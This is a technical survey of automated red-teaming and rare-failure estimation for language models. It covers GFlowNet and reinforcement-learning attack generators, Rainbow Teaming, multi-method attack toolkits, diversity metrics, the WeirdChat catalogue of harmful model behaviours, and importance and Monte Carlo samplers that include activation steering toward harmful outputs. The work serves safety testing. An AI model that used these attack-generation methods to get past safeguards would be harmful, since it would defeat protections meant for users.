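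Most methods reward only failures that an existing judge can recognize, which also limits variety. Casper and colleagues instead sampled a model's outputs and grouped them to get a varied selection (the "explore" step), then had people label the selection and trained a judge on the labels (the "establish" step). When they looked for false statements from GPT-3, people labelled 20,000 statements as true, false or neither, and 18% were labelled neither. A judge trained on an older dataset without the "neither" label led the generator to write nonsense that the judge confidently classified as false.

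### Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the generator as a GFlowNet, or generative flow network, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. The generator therefore keeps writing less successful questions, but less often. If role-play questions in the library have a reward of 0.5, translation questions 0.1, and the other two kinds 0.05 and 0.01, it should write role-play questions 76% of the time, translation questions 15%, and the other two kinds 9% combined.

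The reward combines success with natural wording:

R(x) = t(x)^(1/β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here t(x) is the geometric mean, over several replies, of the judge's probability that a reply is toxic, and π₀(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model. Lower values of β or γ give the corresponding part more weight. In the library example, a β of 0.5 would square the rewards and raise the share of role-play questions from 76% to 95%.

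Training minimizes the loss

[log(Z × π(x) / R(x))]²

where Z is a number that the method learns along with the generator. The loss is zero for every prompt when π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exactly sampling in proportion to reward. In the library, Z is the sum of the four rewards, 0.66. If the generator writes role-play questions 90% of the time instead of 76%, the loss for role-play is only 0.03. If it writes translation questions 2% of the time instead of 15%, the loss for translation is 4.1. Neglecting a kind of prompt that works is therefore costly, but only if training still encounters that kind. Lee and colleagues keep a store of earlier prompts and reuse them, and they also sample from the generator at different temperatures.

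This goal is mathematically close to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The formula for the best generator in the previous example also multiplies the starting model's probability by a term that grows with the reward. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. Much of the practical difference probably comes from exploration during training rather than from the final target.

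The first stage worked poorly on models trained to refuse, where successful prompts are rare and the results depend heavily on β and γ. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected all the natural-sounding first-stage prompts that had succeeded well enough and trained a fresh copy of the generator to imitate them all equally. The final generator no longer samples in proportion to reward, and neither stage samples failures in proportion to how often real users cause them.

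The table shows how often prompts from several generators succeeded on Gemma 2B, the model they trained against, and on three other models. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompts, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
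| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning scored best on Gemma, but its prompts were almost identical to each other, so they tended to work on another model nearly every time or not at all. The two-stage method was slightly less successful on Gemma but much more successful on most other models. Without the second stage, the GFlowNet did worse on three of the four models than an untrained generator given a few examples.

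The complete failure of novelty rewards is harder to interpret because Hong and colleagues reported that their method did get toxic replies from a Llama 2 model. The two groups used different judges for Llama 2, and the weights on the novelty terms can make a large difference to the results. The table shows that novelty rewards can overwhelm the search for failures, but not that they usually do.

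### Deciding in advance what should vary

Novelty rewards and GFlowNets leave testers little control over how the prompts differ. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, instead search a grid that the testers define. One side lists categories of harm and the other lists styles of attack, and each cell stores the best prompt found so far for that combination. Lee and colleagues summarize the method as picking a prompt from a pool and having language models mutate it repeatedly. In outline, one step works like this:

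1. Pick a stored prompt and a cell to fill.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's category and style.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model.
4. Keep it if the judge prefers the result to that of the prompt already in the cell.

The objective is to find the most successful prompt possible for every cell. A role-play prompt that succeeds half the time can't replace a translation prompt that succeeds a tenth of the time, because they belong in different cells. This prevents one pattern from filling the collection, but how well it works depends on the grid. A style that nobody listed has no cell, and repeatedly rewriting one successful prompt may spread the same approach across the grid.

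Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first generate a varied list of goals, then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. In the library example, one goal might be to get the murderer's name through a plot summary and another to get it through a question in French. When the goal is a question in French, a role-play prompt gets no reward, even if it gets the name. The attacker is also rewarded for differing from its past attempts, which encourages it to find more than one way to reach the same goal. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe the resulting attacks as effective and diverse.

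Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used a similar separation in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). For each goal, they asked a large model for 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise the request, which allows up to 2,000 combinations. They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, to write a successful attack from one example and one disguise at a time.

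Training raised the model's average success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the goals it had practised. On new goals, its rate rose only from 20.9% to 29.4%, although another version reached 37.8%. A language model judged success on the practised goals and simpler programs judged it on the new ones, so the size of the drop from practised to new goals is uncertain.

Training alone did not increase diversity, since the untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Most of the variety came from the examples and disguises in the instructions, which training taught the attacker to use well. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to have more varied successes, so there isn't always a trade-off between success and variety.

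Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for diversity. In one setting, it slightly lowered success on practised goals but made attacks more varied and more successful on new goals. Training collapsed when they added it to the setting that had worked best without it. One possible weakness is that the reward compared each attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, so a generator could earn it by repeating a single attack unlike any in that set.

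### What diversity scores measure

All of these results depend on how researchers measure variety. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, to measure how many short word sequences in one prompt also appear in the others. A lower score means more variety. To measure embedding distance, researchers use a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then average the distance between pairs. They can also count how many categories on a predefined list contain at least one successful prompt.

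Suppose a search for spoilers returns these four prompts, one for each genre on the tester's list:

| Genre | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Country house | "Please answer as the butler: whom did police arrest?" |
| Space | "Ship's computer, quick! Identify our saboteur." |
| Courtroom | "Assume the judge's role and deliver a verdict." |
| Historical | "Ahoy, Captain! Which scoundrel poisoned Lord Ashby?" |

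No two-word sequence appears in more than one prompt, so their word overlap is as low as possible. The search has filled every category, with at least one success in each of the four genres.

The embedding distance can be high too. Suppose each embedding has a length of 1, with 0.3 in a direction that represents role-play and about 0.95 in a direction specific to the prompt's subject. The cosine similarity of any two prompts is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives a distance of 0.91, compared with 1 for unrelated prompts.

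Yet all four prompts work by addressing the chatbot as a character who knows the ending. If the developers stopped it from revealing endings in character, all four would stop working. The search has found only role-play failures, although three different diversity scores make it seem to have found much more.

A method can also make the opposite mistake and count two different failures as one because their prompts are similar. "Tell me about this book" and "Tell me about the next book" have similar words and meanings, but the first might expose a failure to summarize a book and the second a failure to describe its sequel.

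Diversity scores are also easy to raise with prompts that don't work. In another test by Lee and colleagues, on Llama 2 7B Chat, prompts from the generator with novelty rewards had an average embedding distance of 0.85, and none of them succeeded. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts had a lower average distance, 0.68, but 62.7% of them succeeded. Measuring diversity only among successful prompts avoids this problem, though the four library prompts would still score well.

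Training a model to refuse the prompts that a method found gives a more direct test. Lee and colleagues did this with a separate copy of Gemma 2B for each method, then attacked every copy with prompts from all the methods. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts best resisted attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet's prompts. This suggests that the GFlowNet found weaknesses that the others missed, whatever the distance between the prompts. The evidence is still indirect, because refusal training can also make a model more likely to refuse prompts in general.

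### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked how attacks lost variety during training. In three runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker was trained against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, which was also trained to refuse successful attacks. Each run had 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and then one to the defender in each round.

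For each harmful request, the attacker wrote 16 attacks and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The training method, GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), scores each attack by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58, whether the four successes are different attacks or copies of one.

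After each update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it hadn't trained on. He divided the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request by its value before training. A ratio of 1 means no loss of variety, and he chose 0.75 as the threshold for a clear reduction.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
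| The same, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

In two runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, then fell as the attacker settled on attacks that worked. A tester who checked only the early rounds might have concluded that training made the attacks more diverse.

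Part of the later fall comes from attacks getting longer in every run, since longer attacks had smaller embedding distances even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the fall was smaller, and he could no longer be confident that it exceeded 25% in any run. He also stopped after seeing low values in all three runs, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

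The runs also show that an embedding score can miss large differences in strategy. By this score, the attackers in runs 1 and 3 had kept almost the same amount of variety, 0.64 and 0.62. A program sorted their successful attacks by strategy, such as presenting the request as fiction or asking for the content in another format. By the last update, 79% of the successes in run 1 used fiction or a similar hypothetical, compared with 32% in run 3, where three other strategies each accounted for at least 17%. The strategy labels came from the same kind of embedding and nobody checked them by hand, but labelling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

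Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tends to reduce variety and that two recent techniques for preventing this did not help. Tava's replication confirms the pattern with a different defender and a simpler reward. He did not run a comparison with a fixed defender, so we can't tell whether training the two models together contributed to the loss of variety.

An attacker's narrowness matters most when a model resists some strategies much better than others. For *OpenRT*, a testing toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) brought together 37 published attack methods and tested 20 models, mostly from 2025. The average attack success rate was 49%, and averages for individual models ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

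The spread within one model could be even wider. On Grok 4.1 Fast, the RedQueen attack succeeded 1.5% of the time, while X-Teaming, which coordinates several AI agents, succeeded 90.5% of the time. Their average, 46%, describes neither attack well. Testing only with RedQueen would have made the model seem nearly immune.

Using many attack methods is a practical way to get variety without relying on one generator to stay diverse. But 37 methods may expose fewer than 37 kinds of failure, since several may exploit the same weakness.

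### A catalogue of unexpected behaviour

In July 2026, the research organization Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 1,300 patterns of strange or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 labelled conversations. The patterns range in severity from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. The published example prompts mostly read like ordinary messages, unlike the gibberish that token-swap search often returns. In one example, a user asks for a good grout cleaner, and the model makes a sexual advance while giving cleaning advice.

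The researchers searched in two ways for prompts that would lead to a given behaviour in a single reply. One method used access to the model's internals to gradually evolve prompts toward the behaviour. The other generated many prompts and tested them without that access.

A language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the replies using a list of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. The searches often exploited gaps in these questions. Under an early version of the self-harm questions, for instance, advice to put ice on the skin counted as a failure. To close the gaps, people labelled replies that the search had found, and another language model revised the questions wherever the judge disagreed with the labels. They repeated this until the judge and the people consistently agreed. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models tested, so it presumably judged some of its own replies.

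After collecting the successful prompts, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar ones into patterns. They then sampled many new replies for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Some patterns produce it almost every time and others in only about 1% of replies. Sampling again also corrects for luck in the original search, which may have kept a prompt because of one unusual reply.

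These rates measure how likely the behaviour is after a certain prompt, not how likely a user is to encounter it. The researchers also had a language model rank the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they seem. The ranking helps readers decide which patterns to look at first but doesn't measure how often they occur.

WeirdChat is better evidence of variety than a high diversity score, because readers can examine the patterns and test whether they recur. But the number of patterns depends on how finely the researchers grouped the prompts, and there is no total to compare it with. Two prompts with similar wording may also trigger different weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, sometimes answers in Russian when asked in English about sacrificing one person to save others. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why, so they can't tell whether this pattern shares a cause with other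 patterns in the catalogue.

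## Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

WeirdChat and earlier methods search for failures that differ from one another. They are not designed to return each kind of failure as often as it happens in use, but a tester needs failures in those proportions to estimate how common failures are and which kinds matter most. Sampling them this way means sampling from the failure posterior.

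Sampling from the posterior returns failures in proportion to their probability, whereas maximizing a score favours the failures that the judge scores highest. The posterior gives every input-output pair that isn't a failure a probability of 0, then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose two failures are equally likely, and the judge scores one at 0.6 and the other at 0.99. A posterior sampler returns them equally often. A prompt generator trained with a KL penalty and a β of 0.1 would favour the second by a factor of about 49, and a search that only maximizes the score would never return the first.

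Most of the methods below keep the prompt fixed and sample only the outputs. That makes the problem easier, but it is still hard when failures are rare.

### Generating outputs and keeping the failures

The simplest posterior sampler is rejection sampling. The tester runs the model as usual and keeps only the failures. This samples failures in proportion to their probability, because the tester does nothing to favour one over another. Since the draws are independent, the tester can also use the Good–Turing estimate to estimate what share of the failure probability belongs to failures not yet found.

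If failures have probability p, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. The library's chatbot gives away an ending once in 10,000 uses, so finding one failure takes about 10,000 draws, and the librarian's collection of 1,000 failures takes about ten million. If the chatbot failed once in a billion uses, the same collection would take about a trillion draws.

At such low rates, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures. A faster sampler doesn't solve this, because it searches for whatever the judge flags, including false alarms.

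### Following partial outputs

Rejection sampling uses most of its computation to finish replies that were never likely to fail. A reply that begins "I won't spoil the ending" probably won't name the murderer, so there is little point in finishing it. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models, shifts computation to beginnings that are more likely to lead to a failure.

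The method needs an estimate of how promising each beginning is, called a twist. The ideal twist for the first t tokens of a reply is

ψₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) = Σ P(rest | y₁, …, yₜ) × φ(whole reply)

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the reply. If φ is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, the ideal twist is the probability that a reply with this beginning will end in a failure. Nobody can add up all the continuations, so the method trains a network to approximate the twist.

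In the simplest version, the sampler works on a large group of replies at once and repeats these steps:

1. Add a token to each partial reply, drawn from the model's own probabilities.
2. Give each partial reply a weight equal to its new twist divided by its previous one.
3. Draw a new group of the same size from the old one, with replacement, choosing each partial reply in proportion to its weight.

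At the last token, the judge's verdict on the whole reply replaces the twist.

Suppose the chatbot begins 1% of its replies to a certain question with "In the end", and 0.9% of those replies give away the ending. Only 0.001% of its other replies do, so the overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. Out of 1,000 partial replies, about ten begin with "In the end". Those ten each have a twist of 0.009 and the other 990 each have a twist of 0.00001, so the ten account for about 90% of the total twist. After resampling, about 900 of the 1,000 partial replies begin with "In the end", and the share that will end in a spoiler has risen from 0.01% to about 0.8%. Later rounds of resampling can raise it further. But the 900 are copies of only ten beginnings, so they are less varied than 900 independent draws.

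Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of the overall failure rate. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs, even if the twist is bad. But a bad twist can make individual runs very unreliable. If it gives "In the end" a low value, most runs will discard those beginnings and produce an estimate that is far too low, and an occasional run will produce one that is far too high.

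Zhao and colleagues train the twist by contrast, raising it on the beginnings of target outputs and lowering it on beginnings to which the current twist gives too much weight. This works best with a graded score that rises as outputs get closer to the target. Xun and colleagues point out that with only a yes-or-no score, the network learns nothing about failures from a batch of outputs that contains none.

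### Checking a sampler from both sides

A sampler can run smoothly and still miss part of the posterior, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a check based on the logarithm of the estimated failure rate. If the estimate is unbiased, its average logarithm is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true rate. For example, suppose two runs estimate the rate at 0.00002 and 0.00018. Their average is the correct value, 0.0001, which has a logarithm of −9.21, but the logarithms of the two estimates, −10.82 and −8.62, average −9.72.

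If the tester has an exact sample from the target distribution, a related calculation gives an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is at least the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. In this example, the upper bound is −8.90 and the gap is 0.82, so the two divergences sum to at most that.

A lower bound alone would be much less useful, because a sampler that never produces one kind of failure can give nearly the same estimate on every run, and a tester could mistake that consistency for accuracy. Exact samples include the missing kind in its true proportion, so they can reveal the omission. But the tester usually has to get them by rejection sampling at 1/p draws each, so the check needs the most computation for the rarest failures.

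### Reweighting draws from a model that fails more often

Someone who wants only the failure rate still needs many failures to estimate it precisely. With n ordinary draws, the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a share of the true rate, is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, bringing this down to 10% takes about a million draws, enough to see about 100 failures.

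Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much the proposal exaggerated it. If p(y) is the probability of an output under the target model and q(y) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

where the sum includes only the draws that are failures.

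Suppose a tester has a proposal for the library in which half of all uses end in a spoiler. For simplicity, all failures of one kind have the same weight.

| Kind | Probability in real use | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.0012 |
| Sequel | 0.000025 | 0.03 | 0.00083 |
| Translation | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Role-play | 0.000005 | 0.40 | 0.0000125 |

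In 1,000 draws, the tester can expect 50 summary failures, 30 sequel failures, 20 translation failures and 400 role-play failures. Their weights add up to 0.06 + 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. Although this proposal heavily oversamples role-play, the tester needs only about 880 draws for a 10% relative error, instead of a million. With a proposal that produced failures half the time, and the four kinds in their true proportions, the tester would need only 100.

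### Failures that the proposal never produces

The formula works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the target model can. If the proposal in the table never produced summary failures, they would add nothing to the sum, and the estimate would converge to 0.00004 instead of 0.0001. More draws would reduce the variation between runs but would not correct this error. With 10,000 draws, the estimate would typically vary by about 4% from run to run, and nothing in the results would suggest that the true rate was two and a half times as high.

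A proposal that produced only role-play failures, again in 40% of draws, would give an estimate of the failure rate that varied even less, by about 1%, but was 20 times too low. The proposal that finds the fewest kinds of failure therefore appears the most precise, and its poor coverage makes the model look safer than it is.

Giving the missing failures a very small probability under the proposal makes the estimate unbiased, but most testers will still understate the risk. Suppose the proposal produces a summary failure once in 100,000 draws, which gives that failure a weight of 6. A tester who makes 10,000 draws has a 90% chance of seeing no summary failures and will then report a failure rate of about 0.00004. If one appears, the estimate rises to about 0.00064, more than six times the true rate.

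The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate is roughly e raised to the power of the forward KL divergence, divided by the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures. Xun and colleagues tested this on 4,968 samplers with known answers, using 960 draws from each. For samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws by this rule, the median estimate was about 7% too low. Estimates from the other samplers were mostly too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of draws needed.

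### Steering a model toward harmful answers

A good proposal has to fail often, and in the same ways as the target model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make one by changing the target model's hidden states. They subtract the average hidden state for safe examples from the average for harmful ones. Adding this difference to the hidden states as the model writes, a technique called activation steering, makes harmful outputs more likely. The steering strength is adjustable, but too much steering makes the model fail in ways the original never would.

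Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target model. One mixes the two models' probabilities for each token:

q_mix = (1 − α) × q_steered + α × p_target

With α at 0.25, every token keeps at least a quarter of its original probability. That alone is weak protection for a long reply, because over 50 tokens the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.25⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of the reply's original probability. The other adjustment is to sample from the unmodified target model after the first few tokens. If the switch comes after four tokens, no reply can be more than 256 times less likely under the proposal than under the target. An automated search chooses the strength of the steering, the value of α and the switching point.

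Angell and colleagues first showed why such estimates are needed. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models and, for each request, compared one greedy reply with 10,000 sampled replies.

| Model | Harmful greedy reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
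| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A version of StrongREJECT judged the replies. Sampling so many replies also picks up the judge's false alarms, so the last column may be too high, but the difference between the columns is still large enough to matter.

With importance sampling, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. They report that 500 replies are enough to estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 replies would have only a 5% chance of finding one such failure.

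The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary replies, and a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among them. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference estimate was zero, so the rare failures that remained were more likely to be ones that ordinary sampling had overestimated. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

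### Copying promising beginnings without training

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples every token from the original model instead of building a proposal. Like twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the method works on a group of partial replies, but it doesn't need a network to learn a twist.

At regular intervals, the method sorts the partial replies into bins and gives each occupied bin roughly the same number of places in the next round. It copies replies in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones, then divides each bin's total weight equally among the replies now in it. Suppose the 1,000 partial replies from the earlier example, each with a weight of 0.001, fall into two bins, one for the ten that begin "In the end" and one for the rest. Copies of the ten fill 500 places, each with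 a weight of 0.00002, and the others fill the remaining 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. The tester can now expect four or five spoilers instead of 0.1, and their weights still add up to 1 in 10,000 on average.

The estimate is unbiased however the method chooses its bins, but useless bins make it noisy. Early in a reply, Liu and colleagues group replies with similar hidden states, because a judge's score is not very informative when there are only a few words to judge. Later they group replies by the judge's score instead.

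The researchers compared the method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with steering, giving each 14,336 samples to estimate how often a small story-writing model turns toxic after a certain opening. The reference rate was 1.24 per 100,000. Over 40 runs, the estimates averaged 1.37 per 100,000 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, 1.67 for steering, and 1.25 for one version of the new method. But the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, and its relative error of about 28% is too large to show whether twisted sequential Monte Carlo or the new method was more accurate. Single runs were also unreliable, since even the new method's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. By the researchers' calculation, the new method's two best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and a version that used only the judge's score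 was less efficient.

On a small budget, a specialized sampler can do worse than ordinary sampling. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with a request about illegal goods, ordinary sampling gave an estimated failure rate of 0.25%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no failures in five runs of 1,024 samples each, although 1,024 ordinary samples would include at least one failure about 92% of the time.

In their most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the definition of a failure after sampling. They collected stories using a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered it so that more stories counted as failures. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was 28.9 in 100,000. From the old samples, twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated 11.3 and steering estimated 12.1, both about 60% too low. The four versions of the new method were off by between 1% and 14%. The new method samples from the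 original model, so its samples still include outputs nobody had thought to look for. The other two methods had concentrated on failures under the old definition, so they rarely produced the newly added ones.

### Other ways to reach rare outputs

Several other 2026 methods divide a very rare event into less rare steps. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier paper from the same group, trains the twist on outputs with moderately high scores before moving on to higher ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models whose internals are unavailable. It defines a series of increasingly severe events and multiplies together the probabilities of reaching each event from the one before. If each step has a probability of 1 in 10, four steps give a probability of 1 in 10,000,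 and each step is common enough to measure directly.

These steps require a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure. Many failures don't have one. For example, an AI agent either attacks a website or doesn't. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no definition of the event separate from the smooth score that trains the proposal, so an imperfect score can slow the search without changing what the estimate measures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for sampling rare outputs, estimating their probability and calculating the error. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments measured how readable a small model's stories were, so they are not direct evidence about safety failures.

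### Turning token swaps into a sampler

All of these experiments hold the prompt fixed, or nearly so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead draw the prompt at random from a specified distribution, use greedy decoding, and estimate how often the model's next token will be a certain target token. The prompts in their eight distributions include strings of English words, fragments of computer code and hexadecimal characters.

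One of their methods adapts GCG. Where GCG looks for the single prompt with the lowest loss, theirs samples prompts from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(M(x)/T)

where p(x) is the probability of the prompt under the specified distribution, M(x) is the score that the model gives the target token before softmax, and T controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores. To sample from this distribution, they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each prompt in proportion to q(x) in the long run.

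At each step, the algorithm picks a random position in the prompt and computes the gradient there, as GCG does. It then draws a replacement token at random, with higher probabilities for tokens that the gradient favours. It accepts the new prompt x′ with probability

min(1, [q(x′) × r(x | x′)] / [q(x) × r(x′ | x)])

where r(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The r terms correct for the gradient's tendency to propose some swaps more often than others.

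Suppose a swap raises the target token's score from 2 to 3 but makes the prompt ten times less likely under the specified distribution. If T is 1 and the swap and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the sampler accepts the swap with probability 0.1 × e¹, or about 27%. GCG would always choose the higher-scoring prompt, but the sampler usually keeps the old one because the new one is so much rarer. The sampler also sometimes accepts a swap that lowers the score, so it can leave a prompt that already works and find others. Importance weights then correct for the sampler's bias toward high scores.

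Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as estimated from about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many ordinary samples, the chance of seeing a token with a probability of 1 in 100 million at least once is less than 0.1%. Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall.

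The estimate is still zero if the random walk never reaches a prompt that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that need no such prompt. One splits the model's final hidden state into two parts and treats them as independent. Combining the first part from each run with the second part from every run turns 65,536 real hidden states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token. This method beat ordinary sampling but generally did worse than importance sampling.

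In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question that comparison. The searches over prompts often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and the original measure of error is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

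They also propose an estimator that moves through hidden states in stages. At each stage, it discards the hidden states with the lowest scores for the target token, copies the rest and shifts the copies slightly. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat the best earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method of pairing hidden states could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias. Neither method returns a prompt that developers could examine, and both rely on assumptions about hidden states that hold only approximately.

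### A benchmark with a billion responses

Because these studies use different models, failures and measures of error, their results are hard to compare. For PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues made a simpler problem with known answers. They chose 20 short prompts from real conversations and sampled 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small model released in 2026. Each response has at most 50 tokens.

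Simple text rules check every response for seven behaviours: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, profanity, a mention of goblins, a word repeated three times in a row, and phrases like "it's not X, it's Y". Most of these are harmless, but they stand in for broader unwanted behaviours and can be detected without a judge that might make mistakes. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 occurred at least 500 times. The benchmark uses 21 of them as tasks, and the probability of the behaviour in these tasks ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

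A competing method may run the model and check whether each response shows the behaviour, but it gets no graded score. It must then submit a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. Without this minimum, the original model would win every task, because its few responses that show the behaviour are exact posterior samples. Generating each response may take at most twice as much compute as generating an ordinary one.

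The benchmark scores samplers on forward KL, using 250 real examples that the methods never see, and on reverse KL, using up to 128 of the sampler's own successes. The forward score is an average over the real examples, each of which can contribute at most 50. A sampler that doesn't reach the 10% threshold is scored as if it always returned the same text, which makes its forward score almost exactly 50.

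The methods that need the least compute leave the model unchanged and either choose among system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message, or add a steering vector. They stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, while both KL scores were still high. The main alternative was to collect real examples by rejection sampling and fine-tune the model on them. This method kept improving and caught up with the others after about a million runs. About 750,000 of those runs went to finding examples, which on the rarest task would produce only seven or eight.

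One profanity task, in which the behaviour has a probability of about 1 in 18,000, gives an idea of what the scores mean.

| Sampler | Model runs to build it | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

In the published examples, the fine-tuned model wrote a plausible answer containing a swear word. The system prompt produced an insult unrelated to the question, and steering produced mostly gibberish. By the rule for importance sampling, a forward KL of 25.1 means the sampler would need roughly 80 billion draws or more to estimate the probability reliably. Ordinary sampling would estimate it to within 10% with about 1.8 million draws.

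Xun and colleagues found no earlier training method more efficient than fine-tuning on real examples. The methods tested included GFlowNet training and the twists from twisted sequential Monte Carlo. These methods learn from the behaviour when it appears in their own samples, and on the rarest tasks it seldom did. The comparison put these methods at a disadvantage, because several were designed for graded scores and the benchmark used the twists without their usual resampling step.

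Some improvements took little extra work. Mixing the 16 best system prompts gave a lower forward KL than using the best one alone, with about the same reverse KL. Blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, lowered both KLs for every method the researchers tried it on.

The 10% rule also strongly affects the results. With about 500,000 model runs, fine-tuning averaged 10.0 on forward KL and 17.2 on reverse KL. When Xun and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1%, the scores fell to 4.6 and 7.4, mostly because the lower requirement allowed them to use versions of the model from earlier in training, which showed the behaviour less often but more naturally. A tester who can discard 99 out of 100 responses can therefore get a much more faithful sample.

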